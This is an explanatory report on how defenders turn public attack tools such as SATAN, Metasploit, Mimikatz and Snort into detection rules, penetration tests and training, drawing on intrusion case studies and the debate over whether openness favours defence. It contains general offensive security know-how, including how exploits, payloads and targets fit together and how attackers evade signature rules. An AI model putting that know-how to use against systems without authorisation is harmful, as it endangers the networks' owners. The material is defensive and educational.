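# How defenders reuse public attack tools for detection, testing and training

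## Attack tools, detection rules and the claim that openness helped defenders

An attack tool is software that finds or exploits weaknesses in computer systems, whoever runs it. Researchers, hobbyists and companies have published such tools since the 1990s, often free and with source code, and criminals have used them to break into networks. Defenders, the people who protect those networks, also run the tools against their own systems and study the tools to learn what an attack looks like on the targeted system. Defensive reuse means using an attack tool to develop detection rules, tests, training or safer software designs.

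Some security officials and researchers believe that publishing attack tools has helped defenders more than it has harmed them, and they now cite that history in arguments about access to AI models. Defenders' reuse of these tools seems like the natural explanation, but whether it is the right one depends chiefly on what traces an attack leaves and how easily an attacker can change them.

### Flaws, exploits and frameworks

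All large programs contain flaws. Most are only a nuisance, but some let an outsider do things the system's owner never allowed. A publicly known flaw of that kind usually gets a CVE number, which serves as a shared identifier. CVE-2023-22527, for instance, is a flaw in Confluence, a program that many organisations run as an internal wiki. An outsider can run commands on a server with this flaw by hiding them in a specially written request.

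An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Researchers often publish a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates an exploit. It shows a sceptical vendor that the flaw is real and lets administrators check whether their fix works, but it also gives attackers working code to build on.

An attack framework packages many exploits, which get an intruder into a machine, with the software the intruder needs afterwards. In Metasploit, the best-known free framework, the user pairs an exploit with a payload, the program that will run on the target once the exploit has worked. One payload, Meterpreter, gives the user remote control of the machine. Command-and-control frameworks specialise in directing machines that someone has already broken into. The most familiar is Cobalt Strike, a commercial product made for authorised testers but also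 used by criminals.

### One intrusion and the traces it left

In June 2024 an intruder broke into an organisation through an unpatched Confluence server. Much of what the intruder used was public software. The DFIR Report, a group of analysts who publish accounts of real intrusions, reconstructed the case in *Another Confluence Bites the Dust* (2025). The account is unusually detailed and lists the traces and the detection rules that fired at most steps.

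The server's logs showed that strangers at many addresses had been trying to exploit the Confluence flaw for months, mostly to run a harmless command that prints the name of the current account. Twenty minutes before the main intrusion, another such probe came from an address that the intruder later used for remote control. The probe left traces in the network traffic and in the logs of Sysmon, a Microsoft program that records activity on Windows machines. The Sysmon entry showed the web server starting a command-line utility, which web servers rarely need to do.

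The intruder then sent a slightly modified version of the exploit from a second address. The analysts think it plausible that the script came from a proof of concept on the code-sharing site GitHub. Suricata, a program that compares network traffic with a list of rules, raised an alert. The rule came from Emerging Threats, a widely used collection, and had been released about five months earlier, in January 2024.

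The exploit made the server download and run a Metasploit loader, a small program that mainly fetches a larger one. Four more alerts followed. Two listed Metasploit or Cobalt Strike as the likely source, while the other two were triggered only by the unusual way a program file was sent over the network.

The loader was stored on the server in a temporary folder, an unusual place for a program. Four times during the intrusion, it created a library file with a random name and then gave the same name to a named pipe (a channel through which Windows programs exchange data). The machine had created many library files and pipes, but when the analysts searched the logs for matching names, they found only the Metasploit activity. Metasploit's published source code shows that the names match because a single field supplies both.

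On the third day the intruder used NetScan, a commercial scanner, to look for other machines on the internal network. NetScan also checked whether it could write to shared folders. That check leaves an entry with a telltale file name in the Windows security log, and the entry triggered a rule that The DFIR Report had written for NetScan.

The intruder then copied over Mimikatz, a public tool that steals passwords and password hashes from the memory of lsass, the Windows process that handles logins. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and some Windows logins accept it in place of the password.) The intruder ran Mimikatz four times, and each time Sysmon recorded a program opening lsass with the same permissions, which were enough to read its memory. Within 15 minutes of running the tool, the intruder had a session under a domain administrator's account, which has authority over the whole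 network. Ransomware began encrypting servers about 62 hours after the first exploit.

Rules existed for most of these steps and matched, but the attack still succeeded. Alerts only protect a network if someone acts on them. The DFIR Report's *Apache ActiveMQ Exploit Leads to LockBit Ransomware* (2026) describes a second case, a February 2024 intrusion through ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Emerging Threats rules matched both the attempted exploit and its success, other rules matched the Metasploit traffic, and Microsoft's antivirus blocked the intruder on some machines. The intruder lost access after a day. But the server stayed unpatched, and 18 days later the same intruder came back through the same flaw, with a password apparently stolen on the first visit. A defender who noticed only the second visit would have had less than 90 minutes before the ransomware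 ran.

### Signatures and behavioural detection

A detection rule is a condition over files, network traffic or logs that raises an alert when met. Suricata rules inspect network traffic, and YARA rules inspect files and memory. A YARA rule from the security company Elastic identified the ActiveMQ intruder's payload as Metasploit. Sigma rules describe suspicious log entries in a common format that defenders can translate for whatever log-search product they own.

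Some rules are signatures, which match content typical of one known tool or exploit. A signature can be precise and quick to write once someone has a copy of that tool or exploit, but it is also easy to evade. *Network Traffic Signature Analysis*, an entry in D3FEND, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, gives several reasons why traffic signatures miss attacks, including that attackers modify their methods, so old signatures no longer match the new variant, and that they encode or encrypt the content a signature would have matched.

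MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has analyzed a public Sigma rule for detecting AdFind, a tool popular with intruders that looks up users and machines in a Windows network's directory. The rule raises an alert when the program's file name ends in "adfind.exe" and the command contains one of five terms that AdFind uses. An attacker can evade the rule by renaming the file. The center's fix is to check the original file name stored inside the program instead. To change that name, an attacker has to rebuild the program or edit its contents, which is only a little harder than renaming the file.

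The center ranks rules on a five-level scale by how hard they are to evade. The original AdFind rule scores one, and the repaired version scores two, the level for rules that match features of a tool the attacker brings along. The Metasploit query with the matching names would presumably score about the same as the repaired rule. It does not depend on any particular file name, but an attacker could break the match by editing Metasploit's code.

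Rules at the top of the scale use behavioural detection, which looks for actions that every version of a technique has to perform, whichever tool is used. One such action is reading the memory of lsass. In the Confluence case, Mimikatz opened lsass with a certain set of permissions. The same intruder installed Process Hacker, a utility for inspecting running programs, on two servers, and it opened lsass with the same permissions. So did injected Metasploit code in the ActiveMQ case. A rule about access to lsass could catch all three, whereas a signature for Mimikatz would have caught only the first.

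That breadth can cause false alarms. Process Hacker has ordinary uses, and the analysts could not confirm that the intruder had extracted any passwords with it. On another network, the same log entry might come from an administrator diagnosing a fault. The center also warns that higher-scoring rules take more research to build. Defenders therefore tend to run both kinds, and the sequence of alerts in the Confluence case includes both.

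### What defenders make from an attack tool

Detection rules are the most direct form of defensive reuse, and published source code can make them easier to write. The Confluence intruder also used secretsdump, a program from the public Impacket toolkit that collects password hashes from other machines. The program left behind a file whose name began with a fixed word and ended in eight random letters. The analysts found that naming pattern in Impacket's source code, where anyone could have found it before the intrusion and written a rule for it.

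Defenders can also run the tool themselves. In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses the owner can fix. *Public Safety*, a 2024 analysis by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes freely available tools such as Metasploit as critical to adversary emulation, which means imitating how real attackers work.

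These exercises usually have two sides. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines a red team as a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack and a blue team as the group that defends against it. If the two only meet at the end, the blue team may learn that it missed something without learning what the attack looked like in its own logs. In a purple-team exercise, they work together and share results as they go. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) explains how to do this within TIBER-EU, the framework European authorities use to test banks and other financial firms with simulated attacks. Purple teaming is now compulsory in those tests, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

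In a rehearsed attack, which is narrower than a full exercise, defenders repeat a known technique or a whole known intrusion to see which of their detection rules trigger. In April 2026, about two months after The DFIR Report published the ActiveMQ case, the log-analysis company Splunk re-enacted the intrusion in a test environment and released the resulting logs, according to its *Activemq Exploit Lockbit Ransomware*. Other defenders can now test their rules against those logs without running the attack themselves.

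Defenders also train on the same material. The DFIR Report used the Confluence case in a capture-the-flag contest in December 2024, six months after the break-in, and later offered it as a lab. Players in such contests break into prepared systems, defend them or, as here, investigate what happened. They collect hidden tokens or answers as they go.

The last and potentially most far-reaching form is a change to software design. A vendor that studies an attack tool may alter its product so that the technique stops working, or works only under rarer conditions. This takes longer than writing a rule and depends on customers installing the new version, but unlike a rule, it can protect people who have never heard of the tool and have nobody watching their logs.

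### The claim and the reasons its holders give

In 2024 the US government was asking for views on AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* answered partly from the history of attack tools. It was written by Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser at CISA, and Aeva Black, who led the agency's section on open-source security. They wrote that after decades of debate, the "general consensus among the security community" was that "the benefits of open sourcing security tools for defenders outweigh the harms". They concluded that society could likewise gain from open AI tools with both defensive and offensive uses.

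The two officials cited no survey or study to support their claim of a consensus. The consensus may well exist, and they were in a good position to notice it because they worked closely with open-source developers. But a belief widely shared among practitioners is weaker evidence than a measurement of what happened.

Cable and Black also note in the same sentence that adversaries often obtain such tools even when nobody has published them. This is a separate reason to think openness helps defenders. If criminals would have stolen, bought or written a tool anyway, publishing it adds little harm, and even a slight benefit to defenders outweighs that harm. Openness could then favour defence with very little reuse by defenders. Both reasons can be true, but evidence for one does not establish the other.

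Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in security, objected to restrictions on Anthropic's powerful AI model Mythos in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* (2026). Saxe cited as precedents Metasploit, fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until something breaks) and Kali Linux (a free operating system loaded with testing tools). Each had raised the same fear as Mythos, Saxe wrote, and each time the argument that such technology benefits defenders "won, because it was the correct one".

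Besides citing precedents, Saxe argues that defenders were already losing, since penetration testers working for Saxe's employers reached their goals alarmingly often. Saxe therefore expects extra attack capability to change less than outsiders fear, and thinks AI agents could supply the labour that defenders lack. Developing such agents would require experiments by a wide range of people, including working engineers, hobbyists and academics, and locking down a model would shut many of them out. Saxe accepts that locking down a model might someday make sense, and promises to say so if the evidence supports it. However, the essay asserts the lesson of Metasploit and Kali Linux in a few lines and does not trace how either one helped.

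The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan come closest to explaining how openness helped defenders, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples are fuzzers and symbolic execution engines, which both find software flaws automatically. Symbolic execution engines do this by working out from a program's code which inputs would put it into a dangerous state. Both kinds of tool have long outperformed unaided people, and anyone could download them. "Since defenders had access to the same tools, they became core defensive tools", they write. Defenders also had an advantage because they have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

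Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough. When malware first began to spread by itself across networks, the balance between attackers and defenders was for a time "completely upset", and teenagers could knock large shopping sites offline. Their example, fuzzers, also differs from Metasploit because fuzzers find flaws that the software's maker can then remove for everyone. Metasploit mostly exploits flaws that somebody has already found, and what a defender gains from it depends on what the defender does next.

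NTIA was more guarded in 2024. It accepted that offensive capabilities in AI models could also help secure systems, but said the added cyber risk from downloadable models was unclear. It also noted that attackers with few resources had been gaining easier access to tools and exploits for years.

### Four conditions

For defensive reuse to explain why openness favoured defenders, four things must hold.

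1. Publication gives defenders something they lacked. The comparison is with what they could have learned anyway, for example from a copy of the tool captured during an attack. In the Confluence case the analysts had both sources for secretsdump, since they unpacked the intruder's copy as well as reading the public code.

2. Defenders convert it. A tool on a website protects nobody by itself. Somebody has to write the rule, run the test, teach the class or redesign the product, and then other people have to adopt the result.

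3. They do so soon enough to matter. Attackers can use a public tool on the day it appears, so a rule or a redesign that arrives years later may have missed most of the harm.

4. The result survives changes to the tool. Attackers can read and edit the same source code as defenders, and they can test their edited version against public rules before using it. A rule that fails when someone renames a file gives its owner much less than one that an attacker can escape only by abandoning the technique.

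## SATAN and Metasploit: testing a network with the attacker's tools

On 5 April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program that searched networks for weaknesses. Unlike Farmer's earlier program COPS, which checked the machine it was running on, SATAN checked machines from across the network, as an intruder would. It worked equally well on the user's own machines and on a stranger's.

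### What SATAN looked for

*Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, CIAC, described the program on the day of its release. The user chose a machine or a whole domain to scan and one of three scan levels. A light scan reported which machines were running and which remote procedure call services (programs that other computers can call over the network) they offered. A normal scan connected to common services such as mail, file transfer, remote login and the web to work out the operating system and the weaknesses it might have. A heavy scan also searched for several specific weaknesses, such as file-transfer directories that any visitor could write to.

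Most of the weaknesses were careless settings on Unix systems. Some servers shared their files with any computer that requested them. Others gave out their users' encrypted passwords, which an intruder could try to crack. A single plus sign in one configuration file let anyone on the internet log in, and according to CIAC, many systems shipped that way.

The weaknesses that SATAN probed were already public. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, listed them and had already published advisories on most of them, some in 1991. Farmer and Venema wrote in the SATAN project's *What SATAN Is* (1995) that intruders had long exploited these problems. SATAN reported each problem without exploiting it, and included a tutorial that explained the problem and how to fix it. Farmer and Venema also had more intrusive tools, as intruders did, but chose not to release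 them.

The press expected a disaster. The project's page *Quotes about SATAN* includes reactions comparing the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses" and to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Security consultant Donn Parker said Farmer should have sold the program only to experts who guarded computer systems, according to the Associated Press' *Satan Software Hits Computer Net*. Farmer predicted that abuse would fall because people could make better decisions about their security. His employer, the computer maker Silicon Graphics, had come under pressure to act and fired him shortly before the release, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*.

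One complaint with some substance, carried by The New York Times, was that SATAN found vulnerabilities "for which we have no solutions". CIAC thought most of the weaknesses were easy to deal with but conceded that a few had no satisfactory fix. For example, the main file-sharing system relied on other computers to identify their users, and the best remedy was to find a different version with proper encryption.

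### A week's head start

CIAC had been working from test versions of SATAN. A week before the release, Fisher's *A Look at SATAN* (1995) explained to CIAC's readers how the program worked, listed the weaknesses and gave a full or partial remedy for each. Fisher thought the safety of any particular system would depend "on who utilizes SATAN first". The CERT Coordination Center examined a later test version and thanked Farmer and Venema for the chance to do so. By release day, Silicon Graphics also had a customer advisory ready, *Release of SANTA/SATAN tool and SGI specifics* (1995).

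Early access mattered because scanning a network takes less time than repairing it. If everyone had first seen SATAN on 5 April, an attacker could have scanned a network that morning while its administrator was still reading the documentation. The bulletins let administrators close the holes SATAN would find before the program was public. They depended on its two authors being willing to share unfinished work with the response teams before releasing it to everyone.

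Administrators could use SATAN to scan their own networks, and the CERT Coordination Center pointed out that this would show them the same information an attacker would get. It also gave a long list of precautions. In its exploratory mode, SATAN could extend its scan to other people's machines, whose owners might take it for an attack. Version 1.0 also had a security flaw that required a separate advisory.

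It is less clear how much defenders learned from SATAN that they could not have learned otherwise. Before SATAN came out, the CERT Coordination Center recommended two existing free checkers, COPS and the Internet Security Scanner. Fisher considered the free version of the Internet Security Scanner weak, with few tests and no real user interface. SATAN probably helped by making a known kind of check easy enough that many more people would run it, and by frightening administrators into running it soon, before others used it against them.

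### Courtney

CIAC's other response was a detector called Courtney, which was already available when Fisher's article came out on 29 March. In *courtney*, an MIT administrator with the username marthag (1995) reported installing it on 4 April, the day before SATAN became available for download.

Courtney read a live record of network traffic and counted how many different services each machine contacted within a set period, according to the notes supplied with the program (*Courtney*, 1995). It labelled a machine the source of a normal attack if the count passed a lower threshold, and of a heavy attack if it passed a higher one. Courtney monitored 30 services, including the ones SATAN probed.

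Courtney was an early case of behavioural detection. According to the notes, it looked for a pattern common to all scanners, including SATAN, because they all have to contact many services to find out what a machine offers. Renaming SATAN or rewriting its code would not have hidden it. But an attacker could have stayed under the detection threshold by scanning slowly or probing only one or two services. Courtney could also miss scans on a busy network, where the monitoring machine might not record all the traffic.

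The general idea therefore owed little to SATAN's source code. The test versions gave CIAC a list of services to monitor and a reason to do the work that month. CIAC's detector soon had rivals. In August 1995, the Purdue computer scientist Spafford (1995) recommended a better and more configurable one in *scan detection*.

The CERT Coordination Center was cautious about all SATAN detectors, which its staff had not evaluated. On 11 April it added a note to its advisory warning that they depended on the quality of a site's logs and might work less well as people modified SATAN. It said the most important thing an administrator could do was to secure the systems. Fixing a vulnerable setting protects a machine from every version of SATAN, including future ones, and from intruders who don't use it.

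SATAN was easy to extend, since anyone could add a probe by writing a small program with the right filename ending. Bicknell (1995), in *Re: SATAN Attacks Everywhere*, a reply on the security mailing list Bugtraq two days after the release, named these add-ons as the main worry. The reply was to Christopher Klaus, who wrote the rival Internet Security Scanner and had mocked the press for predicting hordes of attackers that had not arrived. Bicknell agreed that the press had exaggerated, but disagreed that SATAN was too clumsy for students to misuse. Bicknell's university had the memory and software to run SATAN, and would probably have missed a small scan without Courtney.

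Bicknell also predicted that the holes would be fixed on almost every machine in existence within a week. That was surely too hopeful, since some of the holes had no good fix. The messages and bulletins show that experts responded quickly and competently, but not how many ordinary administrators scanned their networks or how many repaired what they found.

### Exploits with interchangeable parts

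SATAN only listed probable weaknesses. A penetration tester who wanted to show what an intruder could do with them needed exploits. In the early 2000s, each exploit was a separate program with its own way of compiling, and with the payload and targets fixed in the code. H. D. Moore, who wrote Metasploit, told the podcast host Kyser Clark that changing any of these effectively meant rewriting the whole exploit.

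Moore was a penetration tester at a small security firm in 2003. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, recalls that the team tried three times to organize its collection of exploits but had no time to build anything lasting. Moore began a replacement as a spare-time project, at first as a game in which exploits were the weapons. After six months of work on it, Moore had found that almost all public exploits had the same defects. Their writers had not recorded how much room there was for a payload or which characters would break it, so a tester could hardly adapt the code without a laboratory copy of the target.

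Metasploit's solution was to separate three things that earlier exploits had run together. A common kind of exploit sends a program more data than it has set aside room for. The excess overwrites an address in memory that determines where the program continues, and the attacker's replacement address leads to the attacker's own code. In Metasploit's terms:

- The exploit is the method of delivering that data, with a record of how much space it leaves and which characters it cannot carry.
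- The target is the particular version of the system under attack, which matters because the right address often differs from one version to the next.
- The payload runs afterwards, for instance to open a command line for the tester.

A Metasploit user picks an exploit and a payload and gives the address of the target machine. The framework's encoders rewrite the payload to remove forbidden characters.

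A shared format saves more work as the number of exploits and payloads grows. Metasploit 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads by Moore's count. Without the shared format, each combination would have needed its own program. There could have been up to 513 of them, although many pairings would not work because a Windows payload will not run on another operating system. With it, the developers had 46 parts to maintain, and a new payload worked immediately with every exploit that had room for it.

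The shared format also made tests repeatable. A tester could note the exploit, target and payload, and run the same attack again after the owner had applied a fix. Even the first release logged each session on a compromised machine, which gave testers a record for their reports. Moore (2003), in *MetaSploit Exploit Framework v1.0*, recommended the logs to people who needed to track what they had done on each host.

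All of this helped attackers too. A documented exploit and a choice of payloads save a criminal the same work, and the criminal does not have to retest anything.

Metasploit's volunteers worked hard to maintain its quality. The core developers rewrote most newcomers' first contributions from scratch but still credited the newcomers. They also spent 18 months rewriting the entire framework in a different programming language. By 2009 the volunteers could no longer keep up, and almost a year had passed since the last stable release. That October the security company Rapid7 bought the project. Moore announced in Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009) that it would stay open source and would now have full-time developers and an engineer for quality testing. According to Rapid7 (2012), the collection grew from 11 exploits in October 2003 to 1,000 in December 2012.

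Rapid7 had a commercial reason to pay for this, since it sold a vulnerability scanner and expected the Metasploit team's research to improve it. The arrangement gave defenders a free, maintained tool. Publishing Metasploit would not by itself have kept it reliable enough for professional testing.

### From agreed scope to retest

The payment-card industry has published some of the most detailed instructions for penetration tests. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) divides a test into the work done before, during and after the attack.

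Suppose a retailer keeps card data on a few servers, and a firewall is meant to separate them from the office network. The retailer and the testers first agree on the scope. It has to cover the boundary around the card data, both from the internet and from inside the company, and any other system that could affect the security of that data. They put the rules of engagement in writing, decide what will count as success and review past threats. The retailer also gives the testers at least some details of the network. The council sees little value in a test where the testers start without any, because they would spend the client's time and money finding out what the client already knows.

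The testers then look for weaknesses, often with a scanner. Suppose it reports that an office server runs an outdated program with a known flaw. The testers choose the matching Metasploit exploit, the target that fits the server's version and a payload that opens a command line. If the exploit works, they use the server as a base and try to get through the firewall to the card data. The parties should have agreed beforehand on what the testers will do if they reach it.

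Afterwards the testers remove whatever they installed and report each weakness, how they exploited it and what it exposed. Once the retailer has fixed the problems, the testers repeat the successful attacks to check that they now fail.

A scan establishes less than a working exploit does. Scanners often infer a flaw from indirect evidence such as a version number, so they may report a flaw that the vendor has fixed without changing the number. A real flaw may also be unreachable or give an intruder nothing useful. A working exploit confirms that the flaw can be used on a particular machine at the time of the test, and the steps after it show how much an intruder would gain. In the retailer's case, the test would show that a neglected office server puts card data at risk, which a list of individually ranked flaws would be unlikely to show.

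A flaw is also hard to deny once it has been demonstrated. When Metasploit appeared, many software vendors still denied or played down the flaws that researchers reported. Shawn Moyer, a manager at a security consultancy, says in TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* that testers needed such tools to show that systems were vulnerable.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. The testers may have chosen the wrong target, or antivirus software may have caught a standard payload that a careful attacker would have disguised. A test also covers only what the testers had time to try. Scans can cover more machines because they take seconds or minutes per machine, while a test may take days or weeks. The payment card industry requires both.

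### Compulsory tests and unfixed findings

PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards. Five card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, created the council that publishes it. Businesses accept the standard as a condition of taking cards, though it is not a law. By 2008 it required a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to systems, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008). The council advised testers to try to exploit the weaknesses they found. If they got in, it advised the owner to correct the problem and have the test repeated until the result was clean.

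The current version keeps the yearly interval, according to WithPCI's copy in *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. Its wording on repairs is looser than the 2008 advice. According to WithPCI's copy of the neighbouring clause, owners must correct exploitable weaknesses in line with their own risk assessment, then repeat the test to verify the corrections. European financial regulators have gone further and made purple teaming compulsory for some firms.

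None of these clauses mentions Metasploit. The card companies wanted to prevent theft, and might have required such tests even if every tester had still been using private scripts. But the rule applies to a great many businesses, which need enough testers at prices they can afford, and a free, documented tool must have helped with that.

The research firm Cyentia analyses the records of Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Organisations fix only about half of the high-risk findings, and that share has barely changed over time, according to the analyst's account in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report*.

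Organisations that do fix the problems found in testing now fix them faster. The median time to resolve a serious finding fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025). Organisations with more than 5,000 employees took 61 days, and those with 100 or fewer took 27. These medians presumably leave out findings that nobody resolved, so they can fall even while half the problems stay open.

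The published figures are not entirely consistent. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 press release, put the unresolved share of serious findings at 31%, well below half. The two numbers may cover different grades of severity or different periods. These organisations paid somebody to attack them and received a written list of what to repair, so others are unlikely to do better. Managers may also be unaware of the state of repairs. In the survey for the 2026 report, 57% of senior executives said that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

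The case for Metasploit therefore rests partly on a weak assumption, that owners will fix the flaws testers report. When they do, the benefit lasts, because a patched flaw stays patched even if attackers change their code.

### Four years of decoy machines

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, tried to measure what attackers did with Metasploit in the meantime. They expected to find script kiddies, people who run attack programs without understanding them. Metasploit seemed the obvious tool to look for because it had topped a survey of exploitation tools and offered everyone what commercial products such as Core Impact and Canvas had already sold to wealthier users.

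The data came from honeypots, decoy machines with no legitimate users, so nearly any contact with them is suspicious. The Leurré.com project ran about 50 honeypot platforms in 30 countries, each imitating three computers, and had collected almost four years of traffic. It sorted the attacking addresses into about 150,000 clusters. Addresses in the same cluster had similar traffic, so they probably used the same tool.

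The researchers set up the same kind of platform in a laboratory and attacked it with every usable exploit in Metasploit 2.7, combined with every available payload. This produced about 4,000 recordings. They extracted the sequence of ports contacted, the number of machines attacked and the number of packets sent from each one, then searched the clusters for matches.

About 19,000 clusters matched the fingerprints, which was far too many. One exploit matched more than 3,000. Many unrelated programs contact the same port in much the same way, so the fingerprints matched a lot of traffic that had nothing to do with Metasploit. Anyone who turns an exploit into a detection rule has to deal with the same problem.

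Ramirez-Silva and Dacier used timing to narrow the matches down. If a cluster really came from Metasploit, its activity should have changed when the exploit was published. They applied three filters in turn:

| What the filter kept | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Clusters that were new or unusually active when their exploit first appeared, with their busiest day within five days of that date | about 700 |
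| Clusters that passed the same test around the date of a later Metasploit release | about 1,300 |
| Clusters first seen within two days of any release, whenever they peaked | 80 |

Together these make up about 1.4% of all the clusters. That is their share of attack patterns, which is little guide to their share of attacks. In the first group, 21% of the attacking addresses were in the United States, 8% in China and 7% in France, with the rest spread over many other countries.

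Attacks in the first group peaked the day after publication and had largely stopped after one or two days. The researchers had expected a slower rise and fall over days or weeks, as a few enthusiasts noticed a new exploit, told their friends and then lost interest. They concluded instead that the users were organised people who followed new releases closely and probably had networks of hijacked computers ready to try each exploit worldwide.

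That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The first two filters kept a cluster only if its busiest day was within five days of a release, so they would have excluded a slow wave of amateurs that peaked two weeks later. The third filter had no such condition, and its clusters also show a burst, but there were only 80 of them. The researchers point out that they saw few attacks, that they monitored very few addresses, and that simple honeypots like theirs mostly catch sweeps of the whole internet. They would have missed anyone who used Metasploit against one chosen company.

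Some activity also came before publication. In the second group, a single exploit produced the largest spike, one day before the release. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier take this as a sign that people were using some exploits before they became public. If so, part of the activity they measured came from exploits that were circulating before Metasploit included them, so Metasploit cannot have caused that part. This fits Moore's later statement to TechTarget that nearly every recent Metasploit exploit for browsers and similar programs had first appeared in real attacks.

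### HD Moore's Law

The best-known statement of the worry about Metasploit is HD Moore's Law, which the security researcher Joshua Corman proposed in 2011. Rich (2013), in *Shattered Windows*, quotes it as "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". The name is a play on Moore's law about the growth of computing power.

Corman's slogan gives no way to measure an attacker's power. The number of exploits in the collection would be a poor substitute, since an exploit is useless against a system whose owner has patched the flaw. The slogan makes more sense as practical advice, because anyone can download Metasploit, and even an unskilled attacker could break into a network that cannot withstand it. The analyst Mike Rothman described Metasploit to TechTarget as a low bar for this reason. He thought it had improved the defences of people who tested with it, but had also made successful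 attacks easier for many others.

The honeypot study does not fit the law very well, because the people it detected did not behave like casual attackers. But a honeypot would catch little casual use, so the study does not refute the law. The two accounts agree on speed. Rich wrote that newly public exploits became Metasploit modules extremely quickly, sometimes within hours.

The strongest objection to Metasploit came from Pete Lindstrom of the research firm Spire Security. Lindstrom told TechTarget that an organisation can reduce its own risk by using the tool, but that everyone's combined risk rises because attackers can strike long before most organisations have had time to patch. Later figures lend this some support. The bursts in the honeypot data lasted a day or two, while the median repair after a penetration test still took 37 days in 2024. The comparison is rough, because most test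 findings do not involve brand-new exploits, and urgent patches can go out much faster.

David Litchfield, a prominent researcher of software flaws, told TechTarget much as Cable and Black had that criminals would have such tools anyway. That is probably true of capable criminals. But Litchfield had presented a proof of concept for a flaw in Microsoft's database software at the Black Hat conference, and in 2003 somebody built the Slammer worm largely from it. The worm hit 75,000 systems. A patch was already available, but owners had been slow to install it.

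## Snort and Encore: turning public exploits into detection rules

A detection rule can help when attackers know about a flaw but system owners have been slow to patch it, as with Slammer. To write the rule, an analyst has to know what an attack on the flaw looks like, and studying a published exploit is often the quickest way to find out.

Snort, a free program that checks network traffic as Suricata does, let ordinary administrators do this work. In the late 1990s commercial detectors cost thousands of dollars or more, and their owners had to wait for the vendor to cover each new attack. Roesch (1999), in *Snort*, reported that Snort's users had rules for one set of web server exploits within hours of the exploits appearing on Bugtraq, and had rules for another attack on the day it was announced.

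### From a recording to a rule

Roesch, who wrote Snort, described a short method for turning an exploit into a detection rule. The analyst runs the exploit on a test network while Snort records the traffic, looks in the recording for something unique to the attack, and writes a rule that matches it. Writing the rule takes minutes, but deciding what it should match is harder.

Suppose a photo gallery program has a web page that resizes pictures. A visitor's browser sends the page a width, such as 300, and the program inserts the width into a command that runs on the server. The program doesn't check that the width is a number, so an outsider can add a second command after it. A researcher publishes an exploit that sends the width 300 followed by a command that creates a file called hello.txt. Every request from the exploit also carries a made-up browser name, GalleryTest.

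An analyst runs the exploit in a laboratory and records the request. The next job is to separate what the flaw requires from what the exploit's author happened to choose. An attacker has to contact the resizing page, and the width has to contain something besides a number. The browser name, the command and the file name could be anything. The analyst could now write either of two rules:

- A rule for the exploit raises an alert when a request contains "GalleryTest" or "hello.txt".
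- A rule for the flaw raises an alert when a request to the resizing page has a width with anything but digits in it.

The rule for the exploit will almost never raise a false alarm, but an attacker can evade it by changing two words. The rule for the flaw is harder to evade, because an attacker would have to stop exploiting the flaw, provided that Snort interprets the request in the same way as the gallery program. To write that rule, the analyst also has to learn elsewhere what legitimate widths look like, because the recording contains only an attack.

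This is why the analyst runs the rule on harmless traffic as a last step. If some browsers sent "300px", for example, the rule would raise an alert for each of those visitors until the analyst changed it to allow the "px".

Roesch's own sample rule was for an imaginary exploit against a mail server. It matched five bytes of machine code and the text that followed them. Both were part of the payload, which Metasploit would soon make easy to swap. Such a rule can still be useful because it also matches other exploits that carry the same payload.

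### What the flaw requires

*Lifecycle of a Vulnerability*, a chapter in a 2009 handbook for analysts, works through a real vulnerability in the download manager FlashGet. The program requested the name of the current folder from file-transfer servers, then copied the reply into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length. An attacker running a malicious server could send an overlong reply and take over the user's computer.

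The first public exploit sent an answer of 1,332 bytes, but another needed only 356. The rule therefore looked for the code that begins such an answer, followed by at least 356 bytes without a line break. Further exploits could only lower this threshold, for example to 300 if someone published one that needed 300 bytes. Lowering it to 200 as a precaution would risk false alarms, since a deeply nested folder can have a long name. The exact threshold was the size of the buffer in FlashGet's memory, which an analyst could find by disassembling the program or testing when it crashed. Comparing exploits gave an approximate threshold with less work.

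In another of the chapter's cases, the analyst could not write a rule until somebody published an exploit. In June 2008 Core Security announced a flaw in CitectSCADA, a program for monitoring infrastructure such as power grids and water networks. Core disclosed that an attack message began with five fixed bytes, but not what they were. Without a recording of the program's traffic or the time to reverse-engineer the program, an analyst did not know which bytes the rule should match.

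A Metasploit module for the flaw appeared on 5 September, 86 days after the advisory. By running it once, the analyst learned the five bytes and found the field that gave the message's length, and could then write a rule that checked both. The module gave defenders information they had lacked since the advisory, but it also gave attackers a working exploit that same day.

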